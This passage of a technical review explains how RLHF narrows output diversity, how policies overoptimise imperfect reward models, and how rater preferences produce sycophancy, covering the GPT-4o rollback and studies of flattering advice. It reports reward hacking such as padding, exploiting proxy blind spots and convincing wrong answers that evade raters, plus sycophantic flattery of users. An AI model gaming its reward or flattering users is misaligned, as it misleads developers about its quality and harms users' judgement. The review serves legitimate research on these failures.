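Preference training also makes a model's answers to a given prompt more alike. Kirk and colleagues (2023), cited in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), found that models trained with RLHF produced less diverse output than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same narrowing and a related loss of calibration. A pretrained model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, but RLHF can skew them towards the more likely answers.

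The KL penalty is meant to preserve variety, but it preserves some kinds better than others. Always giving a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β × (−log p). A particular long text might have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, so even at β = 0.1, the penalty for always repeating it word for word would exceed 11, far more than a reward gap of 1.39 could offset. Short answers as a group might have a reference probability of one half, so the penalty for giving only short answers would be 0.07. A policy can therefore stop giving detailed answers with almost no penalty while still varying the wording of its short ones.

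Xiao and colleagues focus on a different cause, the reference policy. The trained policy's odds are the reference odds times the reward factor, so they match the votes only if the reference policy has no preference and β is 1. Suppose the reference policy gives D 90% of the time. At β = 1 the odds of S become 1/9 × 4, and the trained policy gives S only 31% of the time although 80% of raters prefer it. If the reference policy never gives a response, no finite reward can make the trained policy give it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores one side's preference.

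They drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one. But comparing individual responses exaggerates the problem for S and D as kinds of answer. There are many more ways to write a detailed answer than a short one, so detailed answers together may be just as probable as short ones.

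Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y|x). The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so the split between S and D is 80/20 regardless of the reference policy. Without a reference, some of the trained model's output was nonsense, including one word repeated hundreds of times. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for responses that the reference policy considers improbable and used the bonus for the rest. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57.

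The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The standard RLHF model in that comparison had a KL divergence of only 0.01 from its reference model, so its mismatch came mostly from the reference model. The new method also more than doubled the average response length, from 108 tokens to 254, and made the output less varied, as measured by entropy. Matching the votes can also leave more voters dissatisfied than necessary. If the 80 always want S and the 20 always want D, a policy that picks at random in those proportions gives 32 people in 100 the wrong answer on average, while always giving S disappoints only 20.

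Recent work still examines the objective itself, including a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen and colleagues titled "KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse". Mode collapse is the loss of all but a few kinds of output. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which cites that paper, links the collapse of a model's default answers to a loss of steerability through the prompt. If that link is general, RLHF could weaken the behaviours that a steering method is meant to bring out.

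Raters' tastes could narrow the output further. Suppose raters tend to prefer whichever of two equally good answers reads more like typical text. The learned reward then contains an extra term, α log π_ref(y|x), where α is the strength of this taste. In the formula for π*, this term raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, so a phrasing that was four times as common as an equally good one becomes 16 times as common. Unlike the S and D example, this would reduce variety even where raters have no real disagreement.

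### Other rewards in the same objective

The reward in the objective doesn't have to come from people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, as the same optimisation with a different source for r. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), for example, a response to a mathematics question receives a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

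With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct response over an incorrect one by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Developers want near-certainty here because nobody prefers a wrong answer to a sum. Two correct responses have the same reward, so under the exact solution they keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. If training makes one correct method more common at another's expense, the cause must be the approximations or some other part of the reward.

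AI feedback replaces the rater with a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form in which people write a rubric defining a good response, and a model uses it to label pairs for qualities such as harmlessness. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but it can remove disagreement before training starts. If the rubric favours brevity and the model applies it consistently, S wins every comparison, and the data omits the preferences of the twenty people who wanted D.

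In Lambert's account, preference training still shapes qualities like length, tone and caution, so RLHF remains the relevant baseline for methods that steer them. AI feedback overlaps with RLHF, since a model's labels can train the same kind of reward model or be used directly in DPO.

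## Overoptimising an imperfect reward

RLHF's training objective treats the reward model's scores as correct, so training also amplifies the errors in those scores. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward and call the quality it is meant to measure the gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is a related term for behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without matching quality, such as padding an answer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

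### Inaccuracy and overoptimisation

A reward model can be quite inaccurate without causing overoptimisation. Suppose the gold rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy ranks a random pair of responses correctly only 75% of the time.

Picking the response with the highest proxy score also selects for large errors, because error can raise a response's score as well as quality can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that the share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of gold reward and error. Here that share is one half. The best-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average proxy score of 4.58 but an average gold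 reward of 2.29, which is still higher than the average gold reward for the best-scoring of 100.

Another proxy equals the gold reward except on one response in 1,000, a confident answer to the wrong question that has a gold reward of −2 but a proxy score of 10. This proxy ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table gives the average gold reward of the response each proxy picks.

| Responses to choose from | Noisy proxy (75% accurate) | Proxy with a blind spot (99.8% accurate) |
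|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

A set of ten responses includes an answer to the wrong question only 1% of the time, but a set of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the proxy picks it whenever it appears. Only the more accurate proxy leads to overoptimisation. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted so little about reinforcement learning in the tests by Malik and colleagues.

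Gao and colleagues separate these cases using an existing classification of Goodhart effects. The noisy proxy shows "regressional" Goodhart, in which results disappoint but never get worse. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to "extremal" Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the training data fails outside it. For example, most raters prefer S to D, so a reward model might learn that shorter is always better, and a policy trained hard against it might reply "Sleep more." The classification also covers features that accompany quality without causing it, such as length in informative answers, and policies that deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

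### The 2022 scaling study

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require fresh judgements at many points in training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

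The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced this overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

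The researchers fitted a curve to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, and R the gain in gold reward. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. This β is separate from the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective, which was zero in all but one set of these experiments. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably doesn't hold for very small distances.

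Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βd. Optimising past the peak reduces the gain, which returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

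For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), so d is about 2.4. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If a model writes only S and D, equally often, then always picking S has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the formula as an upper bound in *Helping or Herding?*.

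Made-up coefficients illustrate how sensitive the peak is to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody would ever observe the decline after it.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reproduced the rise and fall under PPO using openly available models, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

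Adding or strengthening a KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, which Gao and colleagues call "akin to early stopping". This suggests that the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could depend heavily on training settings.

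The divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a divergence budget K, meaning the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its reference, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

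√min(log M, K)

Aouad and colleagues model the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best find the top one among about 2pM, so its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A divergence budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), because concentrating on the best of n responses takes a divergence of about log n. The smaller of these two limits applies. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy votes.

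In their experiments, the gold reward model had 70 billion parameters. The proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion and learned from M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks, far more than M or its square root did. Log M did almost as well, and slightly better in the tests that combined the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments therefore support the claim that the gain grows very slowly with M more strongly than they support this exact formula.

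Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling the data again adds less than 3%. More comparisons don't raise the ceiling if K is below log M, and extra training is useless or harmful if K is already above it. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.69 nats of additional divergence.

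The formula describes a ceiling that flattens, not the fall in reward past the peak, which depends on how a particular proxy scores responses that its data didn't cover. The researchers added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to collecting more votes on the same prompts. They also approximated trained policies by reweighting sampled responses, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

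### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it, at 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline.

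The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Penalising length didn't prevent the decline, so length can't be the only thing these methods exploit.

One reason is that comparisons constrain a policy very little. In the example of S and D, with β = 1 and a neutral reference policy, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives S four times as often as D. An 80/20 policy meets this condition, but so does one that gives S 4% of the time, D 1% of the time and, for the other 95%, a response that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such solutions exist under fairly general conditions. They also trained a small network on a single preference and found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

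### Ensembles and pessimism

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can show that a score is unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

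Suppose three reward models score an off-topic answer 1, 1 and 7, and a relevant answer 2, 2 and 2. The off-topic answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2, but the relevant answer has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each mean also puts the relevant answer ahead, 2 to −1.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty did not overoptimise even at 12,500 samples, but the mean did on the noisy labels. PPO also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed one twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

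Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with preferences from people. They trained 25 reward models of each size from five separately pretrained language models. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked better than those that varied only the later training. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the more varied ensemble beat the supervised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

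Every reward model in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about half of the policy's responses did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was overall quality. When the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble give different scores near the border between good and bad responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their data.

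A pessimistic method discounts high scores for responses that are rare under the reference policy, even if all the reward models give them high scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n is too large and propose a pessimistic alternative that doesn't. Their method replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities rather than the ratio's logarithm. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 has a KL divergence of 9.2 from the reference policy but a χ² divergence of about 10,000. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off.

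But pessimism can't supply missing information. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the best policy by at least a quarter of √C times the reward model's typical error. C measures how rare the best policy's responses are under the reference policy. If the best response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, C is 10,000, and a typical error of 0.01 can lead to a shortfall of 0.25. A pessimistic method also underuses rare responses that really are better.

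A small amount of trustworthy data can help developers decide how cautious to be. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and uses a few responses with known gold rewards to set their weights, because developers usually can't get gold rewards for every response. An evaluator that reasons better is not a dependable substitute for this data because, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such evaluators are not necessarily more robust to overoptimisation.

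### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model, so that it has seen whatever the policy has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

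The extra gain from k rounds is βd log k, so four rounds add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would then be unlimited too.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again using a reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased but was still present after the fourth round, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was most reliable, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

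*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal representations. In one of its examples, a fixed reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. New comparisons would correct this only if raters recognised that the apologies were pointless. If raters liked them, retraining would reinforce the high scores.

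### Limits of a synthetic gold reward

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a "gold" reward model defines what is good. Researchers can then measure the gold reward thousands of times, but the gold model has flaws of its own. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples it chose the standard answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 30,000 samples it chose an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold reward of 0.55.

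Gold and proxy models also tend to have similar designs and training data, so they may share errors that the experiments can't detect. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when a language model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies. The experiments also omit any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them, and that gap can lead to sycophancy.

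A single gold reward also hides disagreement among people. If eighty people always want S and twenty always want D, moving the policy towards S makes the twenty worse off from the first step. The average gold reward can still rise throughout, so a curve based on it would show no overoptimisation.

### Dividing the comparisons

A conditioned reward could give each of these groups the answer it wants, but it needs evidence about each group separately. None of these scaling studies tested conditioned rewards, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and divides them equally among separate reward models, one for each dimension or user. Under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, with every comparison relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the consequences would be roughly these:

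| Separate reward models | Comparisons for each | √log M compared with one pooled model | Divergence budget (log M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 11.5 nats |
| 5 | 20,000 | 93% | 9.9 nats |
| 50 | 2,000 | 81% | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 4.6 nats |

The loss is small when the data are divided among five dimensions and much larger when they are divided among a thousand users. The table probably understates the larger loss, because Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. *UMM-RM* (2025) likewise lists limited training data among the conditions that make reward hacking worse.

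A good design can partly avoid this problem. Raters can judge the same pair on all five dimensions, which takes more of their time but leaves 100,000 comparisons for each dimension. A single network that takes the user as an input can learn the preferences most people share, such as for relevant answers, from everybody's votes, and use each person's few comparisons only to learn how that person differs. Separating groups also removes noise. In the pooled data, a fifth of the votes contradict the majority, but each group's votes on S and D are unanimous.

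*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports overoptimisation even when the reward is a list of separate criteria. In training on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

The two groups would also be affected unequally. If the 100,000 comparisons come from the groups in proportion to their size, the reward for people who want S is learned from 80,000 of them and the reward for people who want D from 20,000. By the formula, the smaller group's divergence budget is 1.39 nats lower. A developer who sets one KL penalty to suit the average user could overoptimise the minority's reward while the majority's is still improving. A conditioned system may therefore need a stronger penalty wherever it has less data.

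## When raters prefer the wrong things

New comparisons correct a reward model only if raters dislike what the policy has learned to do. Even if the reward model predicted every rater's choice perfectly, leaving no errors to exploit, the policy would still learn bad behaviour wherever the answer raters pick differs from the one that is true or good for them.

A developer can tell the two failures apart by asking the same raters to compare the trained policy's answers with its earlier ones. If the policy has overoptimised, the raters will prefer the earlier answers. If the raters' own preferences are at fault, they will prefer the new answers, and the developer will record an improvement.

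### How votes become sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user writes that a glass of wine every night helps them sleep and asks for more tips. One answer agrees about the wine, and another explains that alcohol disturbs sleep later in the night. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the agreeable answer, its reward is higher than the other's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

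Suppose also that the reference policy agrees with the user 20% of the time. Under RLHF's exact solution, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1. A weak KL penalty therefore amplifies this majority preference, just as it does the one for S. If 60 raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have made agreement rarer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this calculation to a model that can agree or disagree in many different ways. In the notation used for the training objective, their result is

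odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m(agree) / m(correct)

where each m is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses of that kind. When β is high, the ratio depends mainly on which kind has the higher average reward. When β is low, a few exceptional responses can decide it. Say every correction has a reward of 1, while agreeable answers have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred, which is so well written that it gets 3. Corrections are far better on average, and at β = 1 training cuts the odds of agreeing by more than half. At β = 0.25 it multiplies them by about 30.

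Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. They generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

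Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, feedback from a chatbot's own users would be riskier than feedback from hired raters.

### Is preference training the main cause?

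In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a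 response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

Optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the assistant repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem less often under best-of-n sampling but more often during reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

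Agreeing with the user is also often correct, so counts of agreement are hard to interpret. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three preference datasets for agreeableness and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, they were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

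Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. This difference is consistent with the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

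Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy comes from stages before preference training. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in how often Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion, from 84.8% to 92.0%.

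This is good evidence that preference training is not the sole cause of sycophancy, but all three models learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method, so the results may not carry over to PPO with a separate reward model. Developers also often fine-tune on responses from existing models. If those models had been through preference training, some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning may have started with raters.

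The findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. If a reward is higher for agreeing with the user on a third of prompts and for correcting the user on the rest, optimising it makes some answers worse while the average barely changes or even improves. The effect on a particular product depends on its prompts, its raters and the strength of the optimisation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

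OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

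OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

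This can happen even if what each signal rewards stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall, but at 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

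OpenAI didn't catch the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because the other results were good. The user trial couldn't have caught this failure, because it measured the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

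OpenAI's account is an "early assessment" rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

### Flattering advice and its effects

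People may ask for advice about a quarrel because they want an outside view. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the advice of 11 leading models with people's. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.

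Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that reflected the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They also made participants less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

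Participants nonetheless trusted the sycophantic models more. They rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the models again, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would give higher scores to the advice that left people less willing to make amends.

In these experiments, however, each participant saw and rated only one kind of reply, whereas RLHF raters normally compare two answers side by side, usually to somebody else's question. Seeing a candid reply next to a flattering one might make the flattery more obvious. The study applies more directly to signals like ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, where people judge single answers to their own questions. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study measured effects on relationships through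 stated intentions, not later behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones had similar effects on participants' judgements and their willingness to make amends. A tone control that made the model sound less friendly would probably not reduce the harm, because the harm came from endorsing what the user had done.

### Length

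Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. It can come from raters, who may take length as a sign of effort, or from a reward model that has learned too simple a rule from reasonable judgements. New comparisons can correct the reward model's rule but not the raters' own preference for length.

The simplest measure of length bias is how often the longer of two answers wins. But longer answers may win because they contain more information, so a high figure doesn't prove a bias. Evaluators get a better measure by estimating how much of a model's advantage would disappear if its answers were as long as its competitor's. OpenAI's early summarisation work used a length correction for this purpose, and it removed only part of the RLHF models' advantage.

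A length-controlled evaluation can make the correction with a logistic regression of the same general kind that Sharma and colleagues used to study flattery:

P(new model wins) = σ(q + cL)

L is the difference in length between the two answers, c is the effect of length on raters' choices, and q is the new model's advantage when the lengths are equal. The evaluator estimates q and c from many comparisons and then sets L to zero. Suppose a new model wins 65% of the time with answers twice as long as its competitor's, and that doubling an answer's length alone would produce a 60% win rate. In log-odds, the total advantage is 0.62, and length accounts for 0.41 of it. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of about 55% at equal lengths.

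Controlling for length with a regression stops a developer from improving a score just by making answers longer, but it can overcorrect. If the new model's answers are longer because they include steps that users need, the regression attributes some of the value of those steps to length. It also estimates one average effect of length for all raters, although the effect has opposite signs for raters who prefer S and raters who prefer D.

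Length is a good candidate for a separate control because a program can count an answer's words and compare the total with the requested length without asking a rater. If a developer also trains the reward model mostly on pairs of similar length, the model will have less opportunity to learn to favor long answers. The eighty can then choose S and the twenty can choose D without making anyone's answer less true.

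### Convincing wrong answers

Raters can also reward a false answer because they don't know it is false. Sharma and colleagues studied this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared an answer that convincingly supported the misconception with two corrections, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why. They made the false answers strong by generating 4,096 for each misconception and using a reward model to pick the best.

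Claude 2's reward model scored the false answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not the people holding the misconception.

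The researchers then gave Claude 2's reward model 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A few of the answers were truthful anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have picked a truthful answer about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model did so only about a quarter of the time.

Training on the preferences of raters like these can make errors harder to notice without making them less common. Suppose that out of 100 answers, a policy gives 80 that are correct, ten that are obviously wrong and ten that are wrong but convincing. Raters who catch only the obvious errors approve 90%. If training replaces the ten obvious errors with convincing ones, approval rises to 100% while accuracy stays at 80%. The developer now has a worse problem, because the raters can no longer identify any of the errors.

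Giving raters more time, expert knowledge or the means to check facts would address the cause, which a separate confidence control would leave in place. At its cautious setting, the model might add "I think" to a false statement, and at its confident setting, it might drop a warning that the user needed.

A brevity control could make matters worse. In this experiment, corrections without explanations lost far more often than corrections with them, so a short setting that removes the explanation may also make corrections less persuasive. If developers then train on raters' reactions to short answers, the reward could favour agreeing with the user over correcting them. Nobody in these studies tested this, but it would be easy to check by stating false beliefs to a model at every length setting.

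### Which qualities should users control?

The user should choose between S and D, because nobody else knows how much they want to read. But whether wine helps sleep doesn't depend on who asks. A person who believes in a nightly glass of wine may enjoy hearing that it helps, but they asked because they want to sleep. One way to separate the two kinds of quality is to ask whether the user would keep the setting if they knew what it made the model leave out. Most people who want short answers would keep it, but few people with insomnia would keep a setting that left them wrong about the cause.

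*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, warns that steerability can give models an incentive to produce agreeable answers instead of accurate ones. As a remedy for sycophancy, OpenAI's promise of more control has the same weakness. Users who dislike flattery can choose a personality that avoids it, but the users most affected by flattery may be the ones who choose it.

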